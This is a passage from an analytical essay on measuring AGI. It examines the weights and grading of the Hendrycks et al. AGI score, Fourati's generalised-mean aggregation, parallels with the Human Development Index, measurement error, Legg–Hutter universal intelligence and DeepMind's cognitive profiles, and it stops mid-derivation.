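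Speed is simpler, with ten tests worth one point each. GPT-5 passed the tests of reading, writing and arithmetic and failed the other seven, partly because it processes images and sound slowly. It reads much faster than a person but gets only the one point for reading that an average well-educated adult would get. Another test measures how quickly a system can move a mouse pointer, so that skill counts as much as all of planning, which is worth one point under reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues explain a few of the weights. For example, visual working memory gets four points while textual and auditory working memory get two each, partly because other parts of the test already cover those two. They give no reason for most of the lower-level weights.

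These weights affect how close a system seems to be to AGI, but they don't affect whether it is one. Let sᵢ be the fraction of the available points that a system earns on part i, and wᵢ the number of points available, so that the weights add up to 100:

AGI score = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₙsₙ, where each sᵢ is between 0 and 1

No fraction can exceed 1, so the total reaches 100 only if every fraction is 1. The choice of weights therefore doesn't affect which systems reach 100, as long as every weight is positive. Below 100, five extra points for mathematics can make up for five missing points for memory.

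The weights matter when the threshold is below 100. Khoja and Hiscott forecast when a company will publicly release a model that scores above 95, and Khoja gives a 50% chance by the end of 2028 and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. Avoiding hallucinations, which are false statements that a model makes up and presents as fact, is worth four points. A system with full marks for everything else would therefore score 96 and pass that threshold even if it hallucinated constantly.

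### Whose level is 100?

The pass marks correspond to different levels of human ability, although Todd describes a score of 100% as the human level and most readers will probably take it that way. For speed and for fluency tasks such as listing uses of a pencil, a system has to match an average or typical well-educated adult. For pattern puzzles, full marks require a score at the 90th percentile of a human population. Several tests of knowledge require the top grade in Advanced Placement exams, which American secondary-school students take for university credit. Hendrycks and colleagues note that this grade often corresponds to the 80th percentile or better among the students who sit them. In mathematics, full marks require solving competition problems and doing multivariable calculus.

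Many university graduates would fail some of these. All of them would fail the visual task that asks for a short video of a grizzly bear catching a fish, because nobody can produce one without tools. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise that generating pictures is a different kind of act for people than for computers, and they include it as a proxy for imagination. They also say that a score of 100 represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything on the test, and that a college degree isn't enough to reach it.

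*A Definition of AGI* gives no total score for any real person, though human scores would help a lot in interpreting GPT-5's 57. If a typical graduate would get 75, GPT-5 is much closer to the definition's "well-educated adult" than it looks. Its profile would still be very unlike a person's, since no healthy graduate gets ten out of ten for mathematics and zero for storing new memories.

A score of 100, like any other threshold within the human range, would still leave many people with an advantage over the system. *AGC-Bench*, for example, reviews studies that gave language models psychologists' tests of creative thinking, including one that asks for unusual uses of everyday objects. The studies generally found that the best models equal or exceed the average person but fall short of the most creative people. A model at that level would get full marks for this kind of task.

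### Scoring by hand

*A Definition of AGI* describes tasks and gives some examples of each, but it isn't a dataset that a computer can mark. A person must judge whether a system can do the tasks, using the best tests available at the time. The paper names existing benchmarks for many tasks, and Hendrycks and colleagues usually treat a good benchmark score as necessary but not sufficient. In other cases a high score is enough, provided the grader has checked that the model hasn't memorised the answers.

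Defining the test by task descriptions rather than particular benchmarks makes it harder to game. If a company has trained a model on a published benchmark or close copies of it, a grader can rephrase the questions or write new ones. The definition also stays current when researchers discover that a benchmark covers only part of the ability it is supposed to measure, because a grader can switch to a better benchmark without changing the task description.

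This approach makes scores harder to reproduce. Two points depend on whether a system's voice sounds natural, and two listeners could easily disagree about that. Four more depend on the pattern puzzles, for which Hendrycks and colleagues have two private sets of questions. Keeping them private stops companies from training on them but also stops outsiders from checking the result. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that different people will give the same system different scores, and they leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable. They don't report how closely two graders agree. Disagreement between graders would matter when comparing two models that scored 78 and 82, but it hardly matters for the gap between 27 and 57, since much of that gap comes from things that GPT-4 plainly couldn't do.

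A grader also has to choose a setting for the model. GPT-5 took the test in its "Auto" mode, which automatically adjusts how long the model thinks. Longer thinking tends to help with reasoning, but the time counts against the model on the tests of speed. A grader who chose the best mode for each task would probably get a higher total than one who used a single mode throughout. And if graders switch to harder benchmarks, scores from 2025 and 2028 won't be on quite the same scale.

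Anyone can publish a score, but scores for 2026 models are hard to find. In August 2026, the website for *A Definition of AGI* still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. When Khoja reshared the essay, he wrote that the newest models had made him more confident in his forecast, but he gave no scores for them. GPT-5 is more than a year old, so the lack of newer scores is a serious practical weakness for a measure of progress.

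### Capability contortions

Hendrycks and colleagues use the term "capability contortions" for workarounds that use a model's strength to cover for a weakness. Their main example is the use of the context window, the material a language model can take into account at one time. A programmer who wants a model to know a large codebase can put all of it into the window every session, and the model will seem to remember the code although it has stored nothing. Another example is using a search engine to supply facts the model can't reliably recall.

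The rules are meant to exclude these workarounds. In the tests of long-term memory storage, the grader shows the material and then has to start a new session with external tools turned off, usually after the equivalent of 48 hours or a week of other experience. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored zero out of ten under these rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues object to long context windows because they are expensive, can overload the model's attention and don't scale to tasks that need days or weeks of accumulated context. Someone who reads 250 words a minute for 48 hours without a break gets through 720,000 words, or roughly a million tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A window of that size could hold all the text from a two-day memory test. But a year of full-time work is about 2,000 hours, or 30 million words at the same speed, not counting anything seen or heard.

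The objection may well be correct, but it concerns performance, and a long enough test, such as one that covers a year of work, would reveal the problem without any rule against workarounds. If a system with a long context window passes that test at a reasonable cost, it is hard to see why the definition should count it as having no long-term memory.

The line between a workaround and a real ability is also unclear. Language models often write out intermediate steps before they answer. This could count as using strong writing to cover for weak reasoning, but the rules allow it. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that a real long-term memory might be an added module that keeps adjusting the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Notes that a system writes and later reads would also last from one session to the next and change with experience, and many chatbots already save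 such notes about their users. One of the memory tests checks whether a system still follows a user's preference for the Oxford comma a week later, and a chatbot with a saved note could easily pass it.

The rule also requires the grader to decide which parts belong to the system. In Vernor Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*, wolf-like animals form packs that think as one person by exchanging sounds, although each animal alone is only about as clever as a wolf. One critic of the AGI score imagines an AI with the same design. A grader who treated some of its parts as external tools and turned them off would be testing only part of the system, and the low score would be weak evidence of what the whole can do.

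A better argument for the rule is that it helps with diagnosis. A psychologist who tests someone's memory takes away their notebook, because otherwise the result would partly measure how well they take notes. Notes contain only what seemed worth writing down at the time, whereas a person can often remember a detail that turns out to be important weeks later. Knowing that a system depends on notes therefore helps us predict where it will fail.

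This is a good reason to include a score without workarounds in the profile. It is a much weaker reason to base the verdict on that score alone, because the definition requires a system to match an adult's versatility and proficiency but doesn't specify how. Graders could publish scores with and without workarounds, and the gap between them would also be informative.

### Are these the right ten abilities?

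Factor analysis can find an ability only if people differ in it. Suppose that scores on two tests, j and k, depend on an ability F that varies between people and on another ability H:

Xⱼ = aⱼF + bⱼH + eⱼ

If F, H and the e terms are unrelated to each other, the covariance of the two scores, which measures how far they vary together, is

cov(Xⱼ, Xₖ) = aⱼaₖ var(F) + bⱼbₖ var(H)

If everyone has the same level of H, its variance is zero and the last term disappears, however much both tests depend on H. An analyst would find F but no sign of H. Similarly, people differ very little in the basic capacities that employers take for granted, such as recognising a chair, so these capacities contribute very little to the differences between people's scores. A theory built on those differences may leave them out, and an AI system could lack one of them and still do well on every ability the theory includes.

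Hendrycks and colleagues reduce this problem by going beyond CHC theory. They ask common-sense questions that nearly any adult could answer. They also include several abilities without naming a matching narrow ability in CHC: avoiding hallucinations (4 points), a natural voice (3), theory of mind (2), planning (1) and adapting to a rule that changes without warning (1). These additions seem sensible, but they rest on their judgement of what AI systems lack rather than on a century of factor analysis, and there could easily be other gaps. For example, the list includes planning a trip but not carrying out a project over several days, which involves checking work and changing plans.

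The grouping of abilities may not suit AI either. Psychologists group narrow abilities under a broad one because they rise and fall together in people, and the doubt that led Hendrycks and colleagues to give reasoning no extra weight applies here too. If the correlations are different in AI systems, the groups might be different. Vision is the clearest case. Khoja and Hiscott report that the best models score 15 to 40 points higher on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a well-known set of pattern puzzles, when they get a description in words instead of the picture. A system that fails the picture version loses points for reasoning, although it may have failed because it can't see the pattern properly. Besides the ten points for visual processing, at least ten more, under reasoning, working memory and memory retrieval, require a system to see or draw something. One weakness can therefore lower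 the score for several supposedly separate abilities. It is also unclear whether a human test measures the same thing in an AI system.

CHC theory is also contested as an account of human intelligence. *A Definition of AGI* cites two 2019 papers on its strengths and limitations, Canivez and Youngstrom's "Challenges to the Cattell-Horn-Carroll Theory" and Wasserman's "Deconstructing CHC". Researchers who start from the theory also end up with different lists of abilities. *The Catastrophic Paradox of Human Cognitive Frameworks in Large Language Model Evaluation* (2025), a preprint that argues against applying CHC to language models, counts nine broad abilities in the theory. The appendices of *A Definition of AGI* mention 13, three of which are combined into one ability, speed. Jolakoski and colleagues reduce the ten abilities to two, fluid and crystallised intelligence, to keep their mathematical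 model manageable.

*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), a framework for interpreting what AI systems can do, also draws its abilities from CHC theory. It uses four kinds of reasoning (quantitative, fluid, visual and verbal) and one sensory and motor ability, which gets half the total weight:

generality = 0.5 × (average of the four reasoning scores) + 0.5 × (sensory and motor score)

A system with perfect reasoning and no sensory or motor skill would score only 0.5 out of 1 on this scale. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch because they want to measure the mind rather than the body it controls. Both choices are defensible, and the theory gives no basis for choosing between them.

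Aguilera Briones reaches a similar conclusion about the AGI score. He gives it some credit because its domains come from CHC theory, which the people proposing the definition can't revise to suit themselves. But they still have to decide how to adapt the tests, weight the abilities and combine the results, which kinds of input to use, and what to allow as memory. Any of these decisions could change the verdict. The point about revising the theory also needs a small qualification, since one of the 33 authors, Kevin McGrew, has helped revise it.

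Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge several other limits. Their examples are in English and not culturally neutral, and the culture questions centre on the United States. The knowledge tests cover only some subjects. They also say that the score doesn't directly predict how much work AI will automate, because it measures general mental abilities and not the specialised know-how that employers pay for.

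The list may also include too much. A deaf professor would lose most of the ten points for auditory processing, and a tone-deaf one would lose the point for musical judgement, but nobody would conclude that either lacks general intelligence. Since an AGI needs all 100 points, the definition would exclude an AI with the same abilities as either professor. So it is more plausible that a score of 100 is enough for AGI than that it is required. Scores below 100 are hard to interpret without the profile. A system with 90 points might lack only hearing, or it might lack all long-term memory storage, which Hendrycks and colleagues compare to amnesia. They therefore recommend publishing the ten separate scores along with the total.

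## How to weight abilities and combine them into one verdict

In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues added up GPT-5's ten scores, so its full marks for mathematics could make up for its zero for storing new memories. That same month, Fourati (2025) combined the same scores with a different formula in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, and GPT-5's total fell from 58% to 24%. Nobody had retested the model, so the drop came entirely from the formula. Fourati argues that a general intelligence needs "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate competence at every essential ability, and that an average can hide the complete absence of one.

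### One formula from the average to the minimum

His formula uses generalised means, a family of averages that differ in how far a high score can make up for a low one. For n positive scores and an exponent p, the generalised mean is

Mₚ = ((x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + xₙᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

It gives these results for the earlier jagged system (reasoning 95, memory 70, perception 15) and the even one (60 for each).

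| p | Name | Jagged system | Even system |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 60 | 60 |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 46 | 60 |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 33 | 60 |
| −∞ | Minimum | 15 | 60 |

With p = 1 the formula is the ordinary average. With p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, the number of scores divided by the sum of their reciprocals. The other two rows are limits. When p is close to 0, xᵖ is approximately 1 + p ln x, so the average of the powers is approximately 1 + p times the average logarithm. As p approaches 0, raising that to the power 1/p gives e^(average of ln x). This equals the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores.

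For the minimum, let m be the lowest score and take it outside the brackets:

Mₚ = m × (((x₁/m)ᵖ + … + (xₙ/m)ᵖ) / n)^(1/p)

As p falls towards −∞, the contribution from every ratio above 1 shrinks to 0, leaving only that of the lowest score. The sum inside the outer brackets therefore tends to a fixed positive number. Its 1/p-th power tends to 1, so Mₚ tends to m.

The exponent also determines how much of one ability can make up for another. With equal weights, a small gain on ability i has the same effect on Mₚ as a gain on ability j that is (xⱼ/xᵢ)^(1−p) times as large. Under the arithmetic mean, the rate is always one for one. For the jagged system, a point of perception raises the geometric mean as much as about six points of reasoning, and the harmonic mean as much as about 40. So a stricter mean still lets one ability make up for another, at a rate that depends on the system's own profile.

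### The area under the curve

Fourati doesn't pick one exponent. He calculates Mₚ for the whole range from −1 to 1 and takes the average height of the resulting curve:

AUC score = ½ ∫ Mₚ dp, with p running from −1 to 1

AUC stands for "area under the curve". For GPT-5, the curve starts at 58% when p = 1 and falls to 50% at p = 0.5, 16% at p = 0, and almost 0% at p = −0.5 and below. Its average height is 24%. GPT-4's score falls from 27% to 7%.

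The geometric mean of any list that contains a zero is zero, so Fourati replaces every score below one millionth with one millionth. He describes this floor as a minimal competence threshold or a noise floor in the measurement. GPT-5's geometric mean of 16% depends heavily on the floor, and would drop to about 8% if the floor were a thousand times smaller.

The range of exponents matters even more. GPT-5's revised profile of 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30 has an AUC score of 23%, and the half of the range below p = 0 contributes less than one point of it. The score is therefore about half the 45% that GPT-5 would get if the range ran only from 0 to 1. If the range ran from −3 to 1, it would get 12%. Fourati stops at −1 because means with lower exponents hardly respond to progress. That is a sensible reason when designing a progress measure, but it doesn't establish how much a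 missing memory limits what a system can do.

One of his two arguments for the stricter score is that it lies closer to results on hard reasoning tests. GPT-5 scored between about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual puzzles, depending on the version, and GPT-4 scored about 6% on BIG-Bench Extra Hard. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark score depends on how hard its makers made the questions. A table in the same paper gives the slightly newer GPT-5.1 about 18% on ARC-AGI-2, 94% on a mathematics competition and 1% on a set of harder contest problems. With so many figures available, almost any overall score will be close to one of them.

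The other support comes from psychology and engineering. People who do well on one broad ability tend to do well on the others, a limited working memory can hold back reasoning, and the weakest component can limit a complex machine. But because human abilities correlate, very few people have a profile like GPT-5's, so human data is weak evidence of what such a system could do. A stricter mean could also count a weakness twice, since poor working memory that makes a system reason badly already lowers its reasoning score. Only further harm on tasks that need both abilities at once would justify a stricter mean, and nobody has measured that harm for the ten abilities in the AGI score.

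### What a few points near zero can do

The table shows what happens to the revised GPT-5 profile if only its score for storing memories changes. The last column uses the floor of one millionth.

| Memory storage | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Minimum | AUC score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 57 | 39 | 9 | 1 | 36 |
| 10 | 58 | 49 | 37 | 10 | 48 |
| 30 | 60 | 54 | 49 | 30 | 54 |

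Raising the zero to 10 adds one point to the arithmetic mean and more than doubles the AUC score. About half of the AUC gain comes from the step from 0 to 1, which adds a tenth of a point to the 100-point AGI score. Fourati simulates a rise from 0 to 30, labels the result "GPT-6?", and says the large gain illustrates that general intelligence is non-compensatory. I think it illustrates a property of the formula, because the gain would be just as large if storing memories had no effect on any other ability.

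This sensitivity could be appropriate if zero meant that a system completely lacked an ability, since being able to remember anything at all from last week may well be a bigger change than remembering somewhat more. But a zero on a test means only that the system earned no points, and under the AGI score's all-or-nothing rules a model could improve a good deal and still score zero. The test is too coarse to distinguish a score of one millionth from a score of one hundredth. Setting the floor at one hundredth seems at least as reasonable, and it would raise GPT-5's AUC score from 23% to 36%.

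Combining scores also requires deciding what counts as zero. On a multiple-choice test with four options, guessing earns 25% on average. A grader could record a guesser's score as 25, or correct for guessing and record it as 0. If the test measures one of ten equally weighted abilities, recording 0 instead of 25 lowers the arithmetic mean by only 2.5 points, but it reduces the geometric mean to zero, however high the other nine scores are.

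### The Human Development Index

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) faced the same choice with a much more influential number. Its Human Development Index (HDI) combines a country's life expectancy, schooling and income, each scaled to run from 0 at a fixed lower bound to 1 at an upper bound. Income enters as a logarithm, because an extra dollar matters less to a rich country. Until 2010 the index was the arithmetic mean of the three, and then UNDP switched to the geometric mean:

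old HDI = (health + schooling + income) / 3

new HDI = (health × schooling × income)^(1/3)

UNDP's reasons resemble Fourati's. It wanted poor performance in one dimension to count directly and no longer wanted the three to be perfect substitutes.

Ravallion (2011), in *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, calculated how much extra income would keep a country's index unchanged under the new formula if life expectancy fell by a year. The amount was $0.51 per person per year in Zimbabwe and about $9,000 in the richest countries. A policy that shortened Zimbabweans' lives by a year and raised their annual incomes by 52 cents would therefore have raised the country's index. The old formula also put a low value on life in poor countries, but the switch to a geometric mean made the gap between poor and rich countries much wider.

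Zimbabwe's income was just above the lower bound, so its income index was close to zero. Because the indices are multiplied together, gains in the other dimensions barely raised the product. *Recasting Human Development Measures* (Anand, 2018) quotes Ravallion's calculation that Zimbabwe would have needed a life expectancy of 154 years to catch up with the next-lowest country, the Democratic Republic of Congo. A system with a memory score of 1 would be in a similar position. For GPT-5, raising a memory score of 1 to 10 would increase the geometric mean more than raising both speed and visual processing to 100.

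Anand also argues that the geometric mean fails UNDP's own standard that changes in any dimension shouldn't go unnoticed. If a country's three indices are 0.5, 0.4 and 0, raising the 0.5 to 0.8 moves the arithmetic mean from 0.3 to 0.4 but leaves the geometric mean at zero. In a related index of gender inequality, UNDP avoided zeros by recording countries with no women in parliament as having 0.1%. Anand asks why it chose 0.1% rather than 0.01% or 0.001%, and the same question applies to a floor of one millionth. He recommends going back to the arithmetic mean.

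Other critics objected to the results. NYU DRI's *The First Law of Development Stats* (2010), a blog post from New York University's Development Research Institute, complained that the new method made Africa look worse than it should. Rodríguez (2010), in *What the New HDI tells us about Africa*, replied for UNDP's report office that the method should be judged on whether it makes sense, whichever region it favours. The institute's rejoinder, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), showed that the new mean alone considerably lowered the scores of the least developed countries, and called for more thought about the trade-offs. Rodríguez seems right about how to judge a method, and for the same reason, a lower score for GPT-5 isn't an argument for the formula that produces it.

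Despite the criticism, UNDP's *HDR25 Technical Notes* still define the HDI as a geometric mean. The case for the alternatives is also less clear than Ravallion's figures suggest. Ravallion (2012) proposed a different index in *Troubling tradeoffs in the Human Development Index*. *The ‘Troubling Tradeoffs’ Paradox and a Resolution* later found that indices of the kind he favoured had more sensible trade-offs but ranked countries less sensibly than the HDI did. An AGI score could easily have the same problem. Its designers should at least publish the exchange rates it implies, such as how many points of mathematics count as much as one point of memory.

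### The minimum and measurement error

Taking the minimum avoids exchange rates altogether, but it makes the verdict very sensitive to noise. Suppose a system's true level is 80 on all ten abilities and the mark is 75. Each test has a standard error of 5, so about two-thirds of measured scores fall within 5 points of the true level. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, each measured score has an 84% chance of reaching 75. The chance that all ten do is

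0.8413¹⁰ ≈ 0.18

Under a conjunctive rule, which requires every measured score to reach the mark, the system would fail about four times out of five even though its true level is above the mark on every ability. The lowest of ten measured scores usually comes from the test with the largest downward error, and here it averages about 72. To pass 95% of the time, the system would need a true level of nearly 88 on every ability. Under a compensatory rule, which applies the same mark to the average, it would pass more than 99.9% of the time, because the average of the ten scores has a standard error of only 5/√10, or about 1.6.

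The chance of passing every test falls further with longer lists, to 3% with twenty abilities. If errors tended to go in the same direction on every test, perhaps because one strict grader marked them all, the chance would be higher than 18%, though still lower than the chance of passing any single test.

Asking four times as many independent questions per ability would halve the standard error and raise the chance of passing to 79%. Testers could instead allow for error by accepting any measured score of 67 or more. The system at 80 would then pass 95% of the time, but a system whose true level on one ability was 70, which ought to fail, would have a 73% chance of passing the test of that ability.

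Noise can also help the developer. A company that could run the original test ten times and publish only its best run would have an 86% chance of at least one pass. A conjunctive rule therefore needs a limit on attempts as well as a pass mark.

### Splitting and merging abilities

Every mean also depends on where one ability ends and the next begins. Someone could reasonably merge the storage and the retrieval of long-term memories, on which GPT-5 scored 0 and 40, into one ability with a score of 20. With equal weights for the nine abilities that are left, GPT-5's results change as follows:

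| | Arithmetic | Geometric | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage and retrieval separate | 57 | 0 | 0 |
| Storage and retrieval merged | 61 | 54 | 20 |

GPT-5's memory is the same in both rows. The arithmetic mean rises slightly because memory now has a ninth of the weight instead of a fifth. The geometric mean rises from zero to more than half the maximum because averaging within the merged ability removed the only zero score.

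Keeping the total weight of the two parts fixed would protect the arithmetic mean but not the stricter ones. For any two scores a and b,

min(a, b) ≤ √(ab) ≤ (a + b)/2

so replacing an average by its separate parts can lower a geometric mean or a minimum but can never raise it. A critic who wants a system to fail can keep splitting abilities until one part falls below the mark, and a developer who wants it to pass can merge the weak parts with strong ones.

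The effect also appears in benchmark results. Fourati applied his measure to 17 benchmarks from a Google DeepMind report, treating each as a separate ability. GPT-5.1's scores have an arithmetic mean of 58 and a harmonic mean of 11. Two of the benchmarks are the mathematics tests on which it scored 94% and 1%. Merging those two into a single score of 47.5 raises the arithmetic mean only to 59 but raises the harmonic mean to 27.

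Fourati also found that many of the ten ability scores in the AGI score would fall sharply if he combined their parts with a geometric mean. GPT-5's 70 for reasoning drops to 19, mostly because of a zero for adapting to a changed rule, which is worth one point out of ten. He concludes that his 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That seems too strong, because the same procedure would give strange results for people. A person with no musical judgement but otherwise perfect hearing would drop from 90 to 25 for auditory processing. Almost everyone has a zero somewhere if the list of abilities is fine enough, so anyone using a geometric mean needs an independent reason to stop dividing abilities at a particular level.

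### Where the weights could come from

Equal weights are the usual choice when nobody can defend a better one, and Hendrycks and colleagues chose them for that reason. These weights are only as neutral as the list of abilities, since splitting one ability into two nearly doubles its share of the total. They also don't give each ability equal influence on how systems rank. If every leading model gets full marks for mathematics, mathematics can't affect which of them comes first, and their order depends mostly on the abilities where their scores differ most.

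Factor analysis offers weights based on data. In the model with one hidden ability F and loadings λⱼ, the best estimate of F gives test j a weight proportional to

λⱼ / (1 − λⱼ²)

A test with a loading of 0.8 gets more than three times the weight of a test with a loading of 0.5. These weights are suited to estimating a person's general ability from a few tests, but a capacity that every adult shares gets almost no weight. Recalculating the loadings from AI models' scores would remove the dependence on people, but the weights would then reflect how companies currently happen to train models.

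Weights based on economic value are easier to interpret. If they are proportional to what employers spend on each kind of work, a score approximates the share of paid work that a system can do. But employers pay for tasks, and most tasks draw on several abilities, so someone would still have to judge how to divide a translator's wage between vocabulary, reading and working memory. AI can also change the weights. Once software translates almost for free, spending on translation may fall, which would lower its weight even though the ability is the same.

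Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to find weights that don't depend on people at all. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment can be any game, puzzle or problem that a computer could simulate. The agent takes actions, and the environment returns observations and rewards. The universal intelligence of an agent π is

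Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every computable environment μ whose total reward can't exceed 1

V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in environment μ. K(μ) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. There are infinitely many environments, so equal weights are impossible. Each extra bit halves the weight, so an environment that needs 10 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20.

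Legg and Hutter give simple environments more weight because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Nearly everyone continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. The polynomial 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers, but its next value is 58. Intelligence tests mark 10 as correct, so they reward people for assuming that the world is simple. Weighting by simplicity rewards agents for the same assumption. The weight depends on how simple an environment is, not how easy it is, so an extremely complex environment that gives full reward whatever the agent does still gets a tiny weight.

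The measure is a compensatory rule over infinitely many environments. Deep Blue, the chess computer, scores very low because chess is only one of these environments, and a fairly complex one. A crude program that records which actions have led to reward scores higher because it learns a little in almost every environment. The ideal agent, called AIXI, maximises expected reward across all the environments with these weights. But the measure doesn't define a human-level score, and Legg and Hutter suspected that people might not score especially well, since much of the brain is specialised for processing input from the human senses.

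It isn't a practical test either, because no program can calculate K exactly. Legg and Hutter suggested generating random programs and testing agents on the environments they describe, and Legg and Veness (2011) worked on a usable approximation in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*. Some critics reject the weights themselves. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions in many environments but doesn't accept Occam's razor as the basis for weighting them.

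Another problem is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in. Kolmogorov complexity is defined relative to a reference machine, in effect a programming language. Any reference machine can simulate any other with a fixed amount of extra code, so changing the machine changes K by at most a constant. That constant hardly matters for the compressed size of a large file, but in universal intelligence K is in the exponent of each environment's weight. Suppose environment A takes 2 bits to describe on one machine and 10 on another, and the reverse is true of environment B. Switching from the first machine to the second takes A from 256 times the weight of B to 1/256 of it. If these two environments dominate the comparison, the switch also reverses the ranking of an agent that is good at A and an agent that is good at B.

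Legg and Hutter acknowledged that the relative intelligence of agents could change with the machine, but they expected the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents and simple machines. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that the effect has no limit in general. They choose a machine on which one environment has nearly all the weight. In this environment, an agent that follows a given policy keeps receiving ordinary rewards, while an agent that departs from it gets zero reward forever. For any policy that a computer can carry out, including doing nothing, they can choose such a machine so that the policy scores as close to the maximum as they like. If AIXI's designer and its examiner use different machines, the examiner can also pick one on which AIXI's first action leads to zero reward forever, so that AIXI scores close to 0 while another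 agent scores close to 1.

Leike and Hutter call the machines in their proofs unnatural, and their result doesn't show that two ordinary programming languages would rank real AI systems differently. But ruling out the unnatural machines requires a definition of a natural one, and they report that the known attempts have failed. Requiring a machine to be easy to simulate on some standard machine only replaces the choice of machine with the choice of standard. So even the most abstract set of weights available depends on a choice that the theory doesn't determine, much as the AGI score depends on its list of abilities.

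Some verdicts don't depend on the weights or the exponent. A generalised mean with positive weights always lies between the lowest and highest scores, so a system that reaches the mark on every ability passes, and one that misses it on every ability fails. GPT-5 scored at least as high as GPT-4 on all ten abilities, so it can't rank lower under any weights or exponent. But GPT-5's own scores run from 0 to 100, so for any mark in between, some weights would make it pass and others would make it fail.

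## Google DeepMind's cognitive profiles and the choice of human sample

Burnell and colleagues' March 2026 framework describes a system by its percentile in each of ten mental faculties. It does not add these scores up, so it avoids the problem of weighting the abilities. Each percentile depends on the human sample, so we cannot interpret it without knowing which people took the test and under what conditions.

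### The ten faculties

Burnell and colleagues drew their list of faculties from psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science. Eight of the faculties are basic, and the last two in the table, problem solving and social cognition, are composites that measure how well a system uses several of the basic ones together.

| Faculty | What it covers | Some of its parts |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Taking in information | Judging depth, following speech, understanding text |
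| Generation | Producing outputs | Writing, speaking, moving a body, operating a computer |
| Attention | Focusing on what matters | Ignoring distractions, noticing a sudden change |
| Learning | Gaining knowledge and skills | Learning from rewards, from practice, from watching others |
| Memory | Keeping information over time | World knowledge, past events, remembering to buy milk |
| Reasoning | Drawing valid conclusions | Deduction, analogy, mathematics |
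| Metacognition | Knowing and controlling one's own thinking | Judging one's own confidence, noticing errors |
| Executive functions | Directing behaviour towards goals | Planning, resisting a habit, working memory |
| Problem solving | Finding solutions in particular domains | Pattern puzzles, algorithms, scientific discovery |
| Social cognition | Understanding people and responding well | Reading faces, theory of mind, negotiation |

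This list gives much more room to attention, metacognition and social cognition than the AGI score of Hendrycks and colleagues, which allots theory of mind two points out of 100. Unlike that score, it doesn't treat speed as a separate ability. Burnell and colleagues want testers to measure speed on every kind of task, because it depends on hardware and network connections as well as on thinking. They also leave out creativity, because people disagree so much about the quality of new ideas.

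The faculties overlap, so one weakness can lower several entries in the profile, as in the AGI score. Mathematics comes under both reasoning and problem solving, and working memory is an executive function but also draws on memory and attention.

The list describes what a system can do, regardless of how it does it. Memory means keeping track of information over time by any mechanism, so a chatbot that saves notes about its users could earn credit for remembering them. The AGI score excludes many such workarounds. Generation includes "thought generation", which is an odd item on a list like this, and Burnell and colleagues concede that testing a system's internal thoughts may be impossible. Generation also includes motor control, so it's unclear whether a system without a body could ever do well on it. The paper says that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently, but it doesn't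 say the same about every kind of output.

### From test scores to a profile

The protocol has three stages. Testers give the system a broad set of tasks for every faculty, give the same tasks to a large sample of people, and work out where the system falls among them. Burnell and colleagues want the questions to stay private, so that the system can't have trained on the answers, and an independent third party to audit the tasks and results. Each task should isolate one faculty as far as possible. Each faculty needs several tasks in different formats, because a format's quirks can raise or lower the scores of people and AI systems.

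A system's score for each faculty is the percentage of the human sample it outperforms. Taken literally, this rule gives odd results on easy tasks. If 90 people out of 100 get full marks, a system that also gets full marks outperforms only ten of them, which puts it at the 10th percentile although nobody did better. Counting each tie as half a win would put it at the 55th. How ties are counted matters because Burnell and colleagues specifically want to include tasks that people find easy and AI systems find hard. Adding harder tasks to the same faculty would spread out people's results, but a system could then make up for failing the easy tasks by doing well on the hard ones, even though the framework doesn't let strength in one faculty make up for weakness in another.

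The simplest way to score a whole faculty is to combine the results of its tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory could do better. This is a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. Whatever the method, they want testers to report the uncertainty in the scores, which comes from badly designed tasks, tests that don't measure the faculty they are named after, and randomness in the AI system.

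That randomness can be large, especially on tasks with many steps. A system that gets a question right 95% of the time will usually look perfect in a single run. Google DeepMind later built a benchmark of 544 simple prompts to test whether a model answers everyday questions correctly every time rather than just once (Rojas, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*).

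### What "above the median on all ten" means

Burnell and colleagues illustrate their method with three hypothetical systems. They haven't measured a real one.

- A system below the sample median on one or more faculties "shows significant cognitive weaknesses" and will probably struggle with some real tasks.
- A system above the median on all ten can match at least half of the sample, and will probably do well in many real situations.
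- A system at the 99th percentile on all ten can match almost anyone in the sample. A caption in the paper describes this system differently, as one that beats the best score in the sample on every faculty, which is a harder test.

The paper doesn't say which of these would be an AGI. The system that scores above the median in every faculty is the obvious candidate for "human level", but the claim that it matches half of the sample is true only for each faculty separately, because the people it beats at reasoning aren't all the same people it beats at memory.

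Consider first how many people could meet this standard. If the ten faculties were independent, only about one person in a thousand would. Human abilities correlate, so suppose instead that scores on each faculty follow a bell curve and that every pair of faculties has a correlation of 0.5. We can then write a person's score on faculty k, in standard deviations from the average, as

zₖ = (F + Eₖ) / √2

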